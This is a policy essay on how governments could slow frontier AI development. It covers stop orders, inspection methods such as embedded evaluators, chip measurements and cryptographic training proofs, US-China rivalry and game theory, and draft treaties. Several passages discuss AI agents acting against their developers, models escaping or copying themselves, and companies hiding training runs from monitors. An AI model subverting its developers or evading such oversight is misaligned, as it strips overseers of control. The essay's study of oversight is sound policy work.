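The 60-day order looks like a good starting point for AI. An agency could stop a training run overnight, then use the two months to examine the model and persuade a judge to extend the stop. OpenAI needed only 11 days to fix the software flaws behind its September incident, so many cases might be resolved before the order expired. If the agency had to go to a judge first, a model could escape or finish training before the judge ruled.

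Perez would also create an emergency power over the infrastructure that AI systems run on, which could let officials order a data centre to cut off a company that ignored an instruction to stop. His proposal concerns systems already operating, but the same power would work against a training run.

All these options depend on Congress having a bill ready. One drafted in the two weeks after a disaster could easily cover only public releases, since those are what most people see. To cover training and internal use as well, the bill would have to name both, because at least three Supreme Court justices would look for clear permission before letting an agency stop an industry's research.

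## Checking that a slowdown is being obeyed

An agency that can order a training run to stop also has to find out whether it has stopped. A company that secretly kept training while its competitors waited could gain a lead of months, so even companies that want to obey have a reason to ask for checks on the others.

### What an inspector has to establish

Each kind of rule needs different evidence. To enforce compute floors, an inspector has to know how many chips the company controls, including rented ones, and what they were used for. The inspector also has to confirm that the customers were real.

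This doesn't mean checking everything. Suppose a company reports 1% of its chip-hours as customer service when they really went to research. That would add a fifth to a research allowance of 5%. If the inspector examines 300 chip-hours chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The calculation assumes that the inspector can recognise research and that the records cover every chip. Both are difficult.

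A limit on training runs is harder to check because the inspector has to show that no run exceeded it. Records can show how large a declared run was, but they can't rule out an undeclared one. The best available method is to account for how every chip was used, because a chip can't have been used for a secret run while it was doing work the inspector has verified.

To check a waiting period, the inspector needs the date when each model finished training and a log of which model did which research job. The log also has to identify the exact version of each model, or a company could retrain an old model and keep its name. To check that reserved compute was used for published safety research, the inspector needs a full list of the jobs that ran on it to compare with what the company published.

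The table compares six ways of getting this evidence, from the shallowest to the deepest.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Secrets at risk | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | The company's own account | False or missing entries | Only what the company discloses | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Violations that many staff know about | Work known to a few people | Whatever the employee reveals | Partly, with patchy legal protection |
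| Outside tests | What a model can do | How the company built it, models it doesn't submit | Few | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal records, decisions and staff accounts | Anything the company keeps out of their reach | Most research secrets | As pilots |
| Data-centre measurements | How hard the chips are working, and roughly at what | The purpose of the work | Hints about model design | For power use, but not for identifying research |
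| Cryptographic and hardware proofs | That a declared job ran as described | Undeclared chips | Few, if the method is sound | In parts, or at small scale |

### Reports, whistleblowers and outside tests

Company reports are weak evidence on their own, but they give inspectors specific claims to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators take a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. Inspectors could use the same method to check a slowdown. They can test a claim that 72% of compute went to customers in March, but not a claim that the company is pacing itself responsibly.

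Whistleblowers can expose a false report. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing staff and protecting those who come forward might be enough to enforce compute floors, if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties. This is plausible for large violations, because moving a tenth of a frontier company's chips back to research would probably involve many engineers, any of whom could report it. A small team could more easily keep one experiment secret. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

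Employees who own shares may also lose money by exposing their company. Congress could offset this with rewards, as it does for securities fraud, where informants can receive 10–30% of the penalties the government collects in large cases. Legal protection for informants is incomplete. California's SB 53, for example, mainly protects employees whose job is to manage serious safety risks, so an engineer who schedules work on the chips might not qualify.

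In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that federal protection for AI whistleblowers could win very large majorities in the next Congress. It might need them to overcome a presidential veto, which takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

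Outside tests are already routine. In June 2026, for example, METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests are most useful for enforcing a limit on capability, and provide only clues about whether other rules are being followed. An unexpected jump in scores might mean that a company kept training during a pause, or that engineers found a better way to use an existing model.

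### METR's access at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators could investigate such a clue by reading the company's records and questioning its staff. In his September plan, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices.

METR's access at Anthropic grew in stages. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews, and METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were honest. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report.

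METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended the work to Google, Meta and OpenAI. It was a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies could keep some information out of the report, but METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions. The assessment covered a single month, but inspectors enforcing a pause would have to stay, because a company could restart its research after they left.

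On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a longer-term arrangement. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company says it will generally try to share architectural details after an internal review if they are important enough.

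METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without a veto from Anthropic, though Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

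These terms followed a dispute. In September, Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October. One of the two people said Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions.

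METR could probably use this access to check compute floors or a waiting period, since it had already examined Anthropic's internal data on compute and AI use for its study of the company's acceleration. A limit on training would be harder to check, because without the model's architecture METR would struggle to calculate for itself how much computation a run had used.

Redactions would also be a problem, as they were in the acceleration study. A law could reduce it by letting evaluators show a regulator everything and publish a shorter version. The public would still have to trust the regulator, but the company could no longer hide the decisive evidence from a body with the power to act on it.

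The team is also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He has a point, since METR's acceleration study alone took eleven weeks. Checking a few specific rules by sampling would take less work than a general audit, but the same six people would have to do both.

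More evaluators would mean more people who could leak secrets, and evaluators attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, including the March theft of a digital key for using public models. It believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. Anthropic's arrangement limits the damage from a leak by keeping the embedded team's work from other METR staff, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects.

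### Who pays, and OpenAI's version

METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic pays its other embedded evaluator, Faculty, which it chose in September. Faculty is the specialist AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

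In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, a combined average of at least $400 million a year. The Institute for Progress recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's CAISI, which would still be far less than one company and its chosen evaluator expect to spend.

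OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to test claims, for example that OpenAI's models haven't tried to subvert their developers during internal use. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable.

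Apollo can't use what employees tell it in what it publishes unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This condition could seriously limit its reports, though Apollo may say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. The terms would be a particular problem when checking a slowdown, since the first sign of a violation may come from a private conversation with an engineer.

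### Access fixed by contract or by law

Voluntary access may fail when inspectors need it most. METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and OpenAI could decline to renew Apollo's four-month arrangement. A company that thought it was close to automating its research could end such an arrangement, or keep the evaluators in the building and stop answering their questions. Anthropic has already dropped its written pledge to pause.

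Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners don't need a bank's invitation. US law lets them examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath, and the bank can't send them away for what they find. Banks pay for this supervision, but the fees are compulsory and go to the regulator, which chooses the examiners.

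Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei's November outline for legislation would give embedded evaluators a similar legal footing, with "employee-like access". For that access to be reliable, the law would have to set consequences for companies that obstruct it. It could, for example, treat missing records as a violation, so that a company gains nothing by withholding them. Whether evaluators should also decide when to slow down is a separate question.

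Examiners with legal access can still look in the wrong place. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office. Around 110 federal examiners worked inside the bank, but the regulators had put none of them in that unit's offices. Inspectors at an AI company could make the same mistake by concentrating on the team that trains the main model while another team does the restricted research.

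Banking law also makes examiners' reports confidential, while METR can publish its findings. That makes METR's findings more useful to outsiders, who can't otherwise tell whether a regulator is ignoring bad news. An AI law could guarantee inspectors access, as banking law does, and require them to publish at least whether each company had obeyed the slowdown.

### Measuring what the chips are doing

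Evaluators mostly depend on records and people that the company controls. Instruments at a data centre could provide independent evidence. Electricity use, for instance, shows roughly how hard the chips are working. This could confirm that a site had shut down, but not that it was obeying an inference-only pause, because chips can run at full power whether they are training models or serving customers.

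Traffic between chips is more informative. In pretraining, thousands of chips work on a single model and constantly exchange updates. A finished model being used by customers usually runs on smaller groups of chips, and these groups exchange little data with one another. An inspector might therefore detect a large pretraining run from the traffic pattern, without reading any of the data.

Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from inference because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks similar to answering customers. Even an inspector who could identify inference perfectly would still need account records to tell whether a request came from a hospital or from the company's own researchers. Detailed traffic measurements could also reveal how a model works, so companies would probably want the instruments to report only a summary.

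### Proving what the chips did

Cryptography could make a company's training records harder to falsify. Developers save copies of the model at intervals during training. The company could give the inspector a fingerprint of each copy, a short code calculated from the file. The code doesn't reveal the model, but if anyone alters the file, the code will no longer match it.

Later, the inspector would choose a few intervals at random and repeat the training from one saved copy to the next on trusted machines. If the run had 1,000 equal intervals, repeating ten would take about 1% of the original computation. If the company had invented a fifth of the intervals, the inspector would have about an 89% chance of choosing at least one of them:

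1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Repeating the work would require the company's code and data, so the trusted machines would have to keep these secret from the inspector. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so the inspector would have to accept small mismatches without letting a false record pass.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the repetition. It lets a company prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the model or the data. But producing the proof takes much more computing than the calculation itself, so it isn't practical for a frontier training run.

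Some AI chips can already sign a statement that identifies the chip and the basic software it is running. Inspectors could use these statements to keep an inventory, as long as nobody has tampered with the chips. The statements don't show whether a job is research. No proof from a declared chip can rule out undeclared chips elsewhere, so inspectors would still need to check sales records and search for hidden sites.

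### A fully verifiable data centre

The Institute for Progress wants the US government to develop better verification before it is needed. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say the technology is meant to enable agreements "between mutually distrustful parties". They propose that CAISI and the industry lead an AI Verification Consortium to build and deploy prototypes. The consortium would also provide test hardware to government, companies and nonprofits, and run prize competitions funded by philanthropists. DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the National Science Foundation would fund longer-term research.

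The consortium would also coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre. Outsiders would have to be able to check a complete record of its chips, connections and jobs without exposing customers' data or a company's models. The site would also be a good place for a trial in which one team tried to hide a training run, another tried to find it, and companies measured how much the monitoring slowed their ordinary work.

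If the trial succeeded, a government could allow frontier training only at sites built to the same standard. Inspectors would then have fewer places to examine closely, though they would still have to check that other sites weren't being used for frontier training. A company might prefer this to embedded evaluators if the proofs exposed fewer of its secrets.

All this would take time, and the AI Futures team's earliest median forecast for automated coding is 2027. A slowdown that began then would have to rely mainly on auditors, staff interviews and heavy penalties. That may work inside one country, where inspectors can enter the buildings and courts can punish false reports. Inspectors and courts may not have those powers in another country, so the institute also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute without the other side's help.

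## Dealing with rival countries

Even a fully effective slowdown in the United States would leave Chinese companies free to continue. Opponents conclude that a country that slows down alone loses its lead to a rival. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued on 20 November that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best defence is for American companies to stay at the frontier. The strength of this objection depends on how far ahead the United States is and how fast China could advance without new American models to learn from.

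### The size of the American lead

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by 4–8 months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than the lead suggests because Chinese developers rely heavily on algorithms that American researchers discovered and on distillation, which means training their own models on the output of American ones. After a halt, their progress would slow as they gradually ran out of American work to copy.

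Together, these figures imply that Chinese developers would advance at one third to two thirds of the previous American speed:

Chinese speed = lead ÷ time to catch up = 4/12 to 8/12

Other estimates of the gap are similar. The Institute for Progress's eight months is at the top of the range. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. That is half the AI Futures Project's figure, perhaps because the two groups disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on copying.

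None of these estimates is precise. Comparisons of released models can understate the lead when American companies hold back their best ones, as Anthropic has done, though Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. A year could also be too optimistic for an inference-only pause, because American companies would keep selling access to their existing models and Chinese developers could keep distilling them.

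A partial slowdown uses up the lead more slowly than a halt. Suppose the lead is L months, China advances at a fraction c of the old American speed, and restrictions leave American companies at a fraction m. If c is larger than m, China catches up after:

L ÷ (c − m) months

If American companies cut research from 60% to 10% of their compute, the square-root rule puts m, their speed as a fraction of their current speed, at about 0.41. A six-month lead over a China moving at half the current American speed would then last about 65 months, compared with 12 under a halt. With an eight-month lead and a Chinese speed of two thirds, it would last about 31 months. These figures are only illustrations, because both countries' speeds would change over such long periods. Still, the objection is much weaker against compute floors than against a halt.

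A six-month lead may be worth more later, because if AI research accelerates, six months could separate systems of very different ability. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. For that to work, American officials would have to know how good the best Chinese models are and act early enough for companies to train new models of their own. A country that stops alone could therefore safely gain less than the full year.

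China might also slow down without an agreement, since its leaders have their own reasons to want AI to be safe. According to the project, parallel rules in China and the United States could grow into a formal deal, and experience with domestic rules would help American negotiators design one.

### Model security and export controls

Better security could make the American lead last longer. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign government. If spies can copy each new model, China will have it soon after the United States does, however fast American companies move. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

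The United States might therefore reach superhuman AI with a larger lead if it slowed capability research and rushed to improve security. But if companies spent that time on new products, their models would be just as easy to steal.

Export controls limit the chips and chip-making equipment that a rival can buy. This limits how many experiments Chinese researchers can run, but it can't stop them from using an algorithm they have read about. If controls left China with a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have, its research would go half as fast, according to the square-root rule. Controls do less to prevent distillation, which needs less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch.

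American controls have exceptions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the government lets Nvidia sell China its H200 processors under licence. But the Commerce Department moved in November to restrict remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*.

The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, argues in the same editorial that the race is intensifying and that two technology blocs are forming. The American-led Pax Silica, which has 26 signatories, aims to secure AI supply chains and reduce dependence on China. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, and it has grown to 37 members. The blocs are loose, since Pax Silica is non-binding and Kazakhstan has joined both. China also has leverage because it is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic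 minerals.

Controls on chips give China a reason to make its own. If it succeeded, the United States would lose some of its lead, and inspectors would find it harder to count the world's chips under any later agreement. Barnett therefore wants controls on manufacturing equipment, which make it harder to build a second supply chain.

He also proposes that governments limit direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power instead. Rented chips stay in a few large data centres, where inspectors can find them. The November restriction on remote access may protect the American lead, but it could push some companies towards smuggled or Chinese-made chips.

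### When both sides face the same choice

Each country's best decision depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. Conitzer analyses this as a game in which two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts gains a benefit of 1, and the other gains nothing. Starting also causes expected damage r, which both suffer equally.

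In the first version of the game, the damage adds up, so each country suffers 2r if both start. The table shows one country's payoffs.

| Its choice | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Hold back | −r | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, a country that starts changes its own result by 1 − r. There are three cases:

- If r is below 1/2, both countries start, and both are better off than if neither had. At r = 1/4, each gets 1/2.
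- If r is between 1/2 and 1, each country still gains by starting, but both end up worse off than if neither had. At r = 3/4, each gets −1/2. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If r is above 1, starting hurts the country that does it, so neither should start even if the other does.

Conitzer attended an AI safety event in October and thinks most people there would put r well above 3/2.

In the second version, another project adds no further risk. This would be true if recursive self-improvement either always ended in disaster or never did, and nobody knew which.

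| Its choice | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Hold back | −r | 0 |

If r is 3/2, each country does best by copying its rival. A country loses 1/2 if it starts alone. If its rival starts, it loses 3/2 by holding back but only 1/2 by starting too. So neither country has a reason to change course when both hold back or both start. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

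Conitzer compares rival countries in an AI race to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Either could burn down the whole building by lighting a candle, so if one is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too. He suggests the neighbours could have formed this habit when they had only tiny candles and kept it up when they got large ones. Countries may likewise expect a race to recursive self-improvement because they are used to racing with weaker AI.

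The second version gives diplomats a better chance. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating on an agreement, so the agreement needs penalties. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat if it is confident enough in the other. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. From the second table, holding back is the better choice when:

q > 1/r

A country has to be more than two-thirds sure of its rival at r = 3/2, but only a quarter sure at r = 4. Leaders who think the danger is extreme therefore need less reassurance from each other than leaders who think it is moderate.

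Conitzer expects the real situation to fall between the two versions. For example, if a second project added half as much damage as the first, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma for r between 2/3 and 1, and a stag hunt for r between 1 and 2.

In all these versions, a government that puts r below 1 will start recursive self-improvement regardless of what its rival does. Without penalties, an agreement can hold only if both governments believe that recursive self-improvement would do them more harm than good. Bessent's remarks suggest that the American government doesn't believe this about frontier AI in general.

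In the game, both players also choose only once, whereas real governments can watch each other and respond over time. The AI Futures Project, for instance, would let the United States tighten its ceiling on risk if China regulated its companies and relax it if China sped up. Conitzer adds that countries could make the choice easier to recognise by agreeing on a red line.

### The MIRI draft agreement

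In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty and bring in other countries, because a deal between the two alone would last only until the next developer caught up. Scher and colleagues expected that to take a couple of years, but it could happen sooner if David Bellamy's Emirati-backed institute really is only six months behind the leaders.

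The draft sets limits on the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model.

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ to train an existing model further | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train its R1 model, so under the treaty it couldn't train R1 again. Companies could keep running the models they already had.

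Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would leave almost all private individuals alone. It also makes secret training very slow. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. At half that speed, reaching the 10²⁴ limit would take about four years:

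10²⁴ ÷ (0.8 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds

Better algorithms would steadily weaken this protection. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two thirds each year, then after three years the same small cluster could match that four-year run in less than two months. A single invention can also bring a sudden improvement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

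The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the monitoring, but exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to make the limits last. Members would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. An unfamiliar method in a permitted training run would also be evidence of banned research.

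To enforce the treaty, members would deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out. They would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Barnett, who also worked on the draft, writes that extreme cases might require military force. The treaty would treat any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so members wouldn't have to prove intent before acting.

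The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. Experts generally credit the nuclear treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea joined and later left. Scher and colleagues think a single failure of this kind with superintelligence could be fatal, so their treaty would have to work better than the nuclear one.

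They concede that their plan would end the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and give governments powers they could abuse, but argue that a race would be worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. The plan would also leave the chips in existence, so a country that openly quit could resume training quickly. If members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

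Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments aren't ready to sign the treaty. They suggest working towards it in stages, starting with transparency and other ways to build confidence.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a detailed scenario, called Plan A, that would let AI become much more capable before its development stopped. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under Plan A, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

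In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin. In the scenario, the countries reach their agreement in 2029. They hold AI at about the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035, then pause until 2040 to improve alignment and safety. Life still changes quickly, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work.

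Under the agreement, all AI research becomes public. This discourages capability research, lets researchers everywhere look for safety problems, and leaves inspectors with less to uncover. The AI Futures Project is less keen on the United States doing this alone, since Chinese companies could use American discoveries without publishing their own. The United States would lose less by publishing if Chinese companies were going to steal those discoveries anyway.

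The countries would also modify data centres so that the chips could run finished models but not train new ones. If they hadn't prepared for this in advance, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while. Under a lasting agreement, a great deal of compute could build up that wasn't being used for capability research. Countries could use it to start a sudden race if the agreement collapsed, so the plan includes a threat to destroy that compute.

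An international deal takes longer to arrange than a domestic slowdown. The two countries would have to agree on auditors, for example, and each would probably want more access than an American regulator would need at home. But the project thinks a deal could gain years or even decades to develop a workable ceiling on risk.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | No superintelligence until it is safe | Superintelligence in 2040 |
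| AI research | Largely banned if it advances general AI | Public |
| Highest level of AI before the long stop | Below systems that can automate AI research | About that of top human experts |
| One way it could fail | Secret research makes small clusters dangerous | Published research helps countries with hidden chips |

Governments may find Plan A easier to accept than the MIRI draft because they could benefit from stronger AI before the long pause. But Plan A's collapse would be more dangerous, since by then both countries would have systems that could do much of the work of building superintelligence. The MIRI draft is meant to prevent them from getting such systems.

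### How governments could lose the ability to slow AI

Both plans assume that governments will still be able to impose limits when they decide to. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes 15 developments that could make this much harder or impossible, and classifies them by how easily governments could reverse them.

| Can governments reverse it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms, new approaches that need far less compute, the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of an autonomous one |
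| Difficult | Untracked chips, more chip makers, training across many small sites, failed limits on research, dependence on AI, a less cooperative world |
| Possible | Tampering with monitoring, lobbying by AI companies, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement |

Several of the obstacles to controlling AI chips make the others worse. Smugglers and legitimate sellers are spreading chips to more places, and governments that expect a ban might hoard them. Some chips may also be in military data centres that foreign inspectors can't enter. If developers learn to train one large model across many small sites, those untracked chips become more useful. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips developers need.

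Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but each step would intrude on more people. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single home computer could eventually train a dangerous model.

A dangerous model could end the option much sooner. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly or substantially help build dangerous successors. A company that trained one couldn't prove that it had deleted every copy, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Other countries would have to allow for the possibility that the model still existed. Since a few processors can run it, they would need to monitor far more than the large data centres used for frontier training.

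If the developer released the weights, or someone stole them, stopping people from using the model could become practically impossible. A model that could copy itself to new computers would be even harder to contain. Barnett cites a RAND report that explores extreme responses, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet, but he thinks even these might fail.

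Some of this may already be happening. Scher and colleagues thought their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but they assumed that existing models were safe enough to keep running. Claude has since taken on a growing role in Anthropic's research. That may not make Claude dangerous in Barnett's sense, but a treaty that allowed unlimited use of existing models would be less reliable today than it would have been in 2025.

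Nobody knows exactly when limits would stop working, so Barnett wants governments to prepare early. He suggests building tamper-resistant location trackers into new AI chips, requiring companies to report their models' capabilities, and sharing the locations of major data centres with rivals. These steps are much less burdensome than a halt and wouldn't commit anyone to one. However, without a clear warning sign, it is also hard to tell when such precautions have gone far enough.

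The countries would also have to be willing to negotiate. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. A war between the United States and China would make even basic talks on AI infeasible and could push both countries to develop AI faster.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have started talking about AI, though not about limits like these. They held their first dialogue on it during trade negotiations in September, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping that month.

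After the meeting, both governments announced further talks in November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their official statements, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the dialogue. The Americans call it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese call it the "AI Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respects the American wording.

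The incident channel still needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests one likely reason to use it is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree which reports to share. Google took about four months to disclose its Gemini break-ins, so if the channel relied on voluntary reports, the governments could learn of an incident too late to respond.

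On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could influence a future slowdown more than the incident channel would. If both governments used similar tests and found the same dangers, they would be more likely to agree on the size of the risk.

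Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that this wasn't in any written statement. Trump told reporters that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". On the day of the meeting, he had told an economic summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. It isn't clear what regulation he would accept.

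Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Neither government has announced any limit on training or research as a result of the talks.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they still disagree about American controls on AI chips.

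## Choosing who should hold the power

In 2026, company executives made most of the decisions to slow down, although the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Many people inside and outside the companies want someone else to hold this power, but they disagree about who.

### Six tests for a holder

| Test | What the holder needs |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Early information about unreleased models and the skill to interpret it |
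| Speed | The ability to act before a model has helped to build its successor |
| Reach | Power over training and internal use as well as release, at every company that matters |
| Independence | Nothing to gain from a faster race |
| Legitimacy | A right to decide that the people affected will accept |
| Resistance to abuse | Someone who can stop the holder from using the power for other purposes |

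A person or institution that does well on one criterion for holding this power often does badly on another. The people who know most about a model work for the company that profits from it. One official can act faster than a committee but can also more easily punish a company for political reasons.

### How organisations give control away

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that people lose control to AI because organisations give it away, not because AI takes it. Organisations do this one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to say no. AI companies build the models and decide what to do with them. Outside evaluators can examine the models and warn of problems, but can't stop anything. Investors mostly reward speed, and governments can regulate only within their own borders.

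OpenAI's July incident fits this description, because the staff who noticed the first warning signs weren't the leaders who let the tests resume.

Rosenbacke and colleagues say that people have control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time to change the outcome, and if they are held accountable for failing to act. The researchers ask every company to state publicly who inside it can stop a model, which outsiders check that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A proper answer would include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested, because they consider an untested power to stop unproven.

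A company could publish all this without slowing down, and Rosenbacke and colleagues at first ask only that it publish. They expect contracts and laws to follow, because almost all of the fifty older mechanisms they studied, from football referees to missile inspections, began as a single rule. But people remember the mechanisms that lasted, so we can't tell from the list how many single rules never developed further. Their demand for a tested way to stop is more useful, because an untested power may fail the first time someone tries to use it.

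### Companies and their boards

A company's executives can find out about a dangerous model before any outsider, and they can stop work on it the same day without anyone's permission. The Indian Express quotes Amodei's argument that AI is advancing faster than legislators can act, and that companies should therefore set standards together in the meantime.

Amodei also thinks one company's good practices can spread to others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice.

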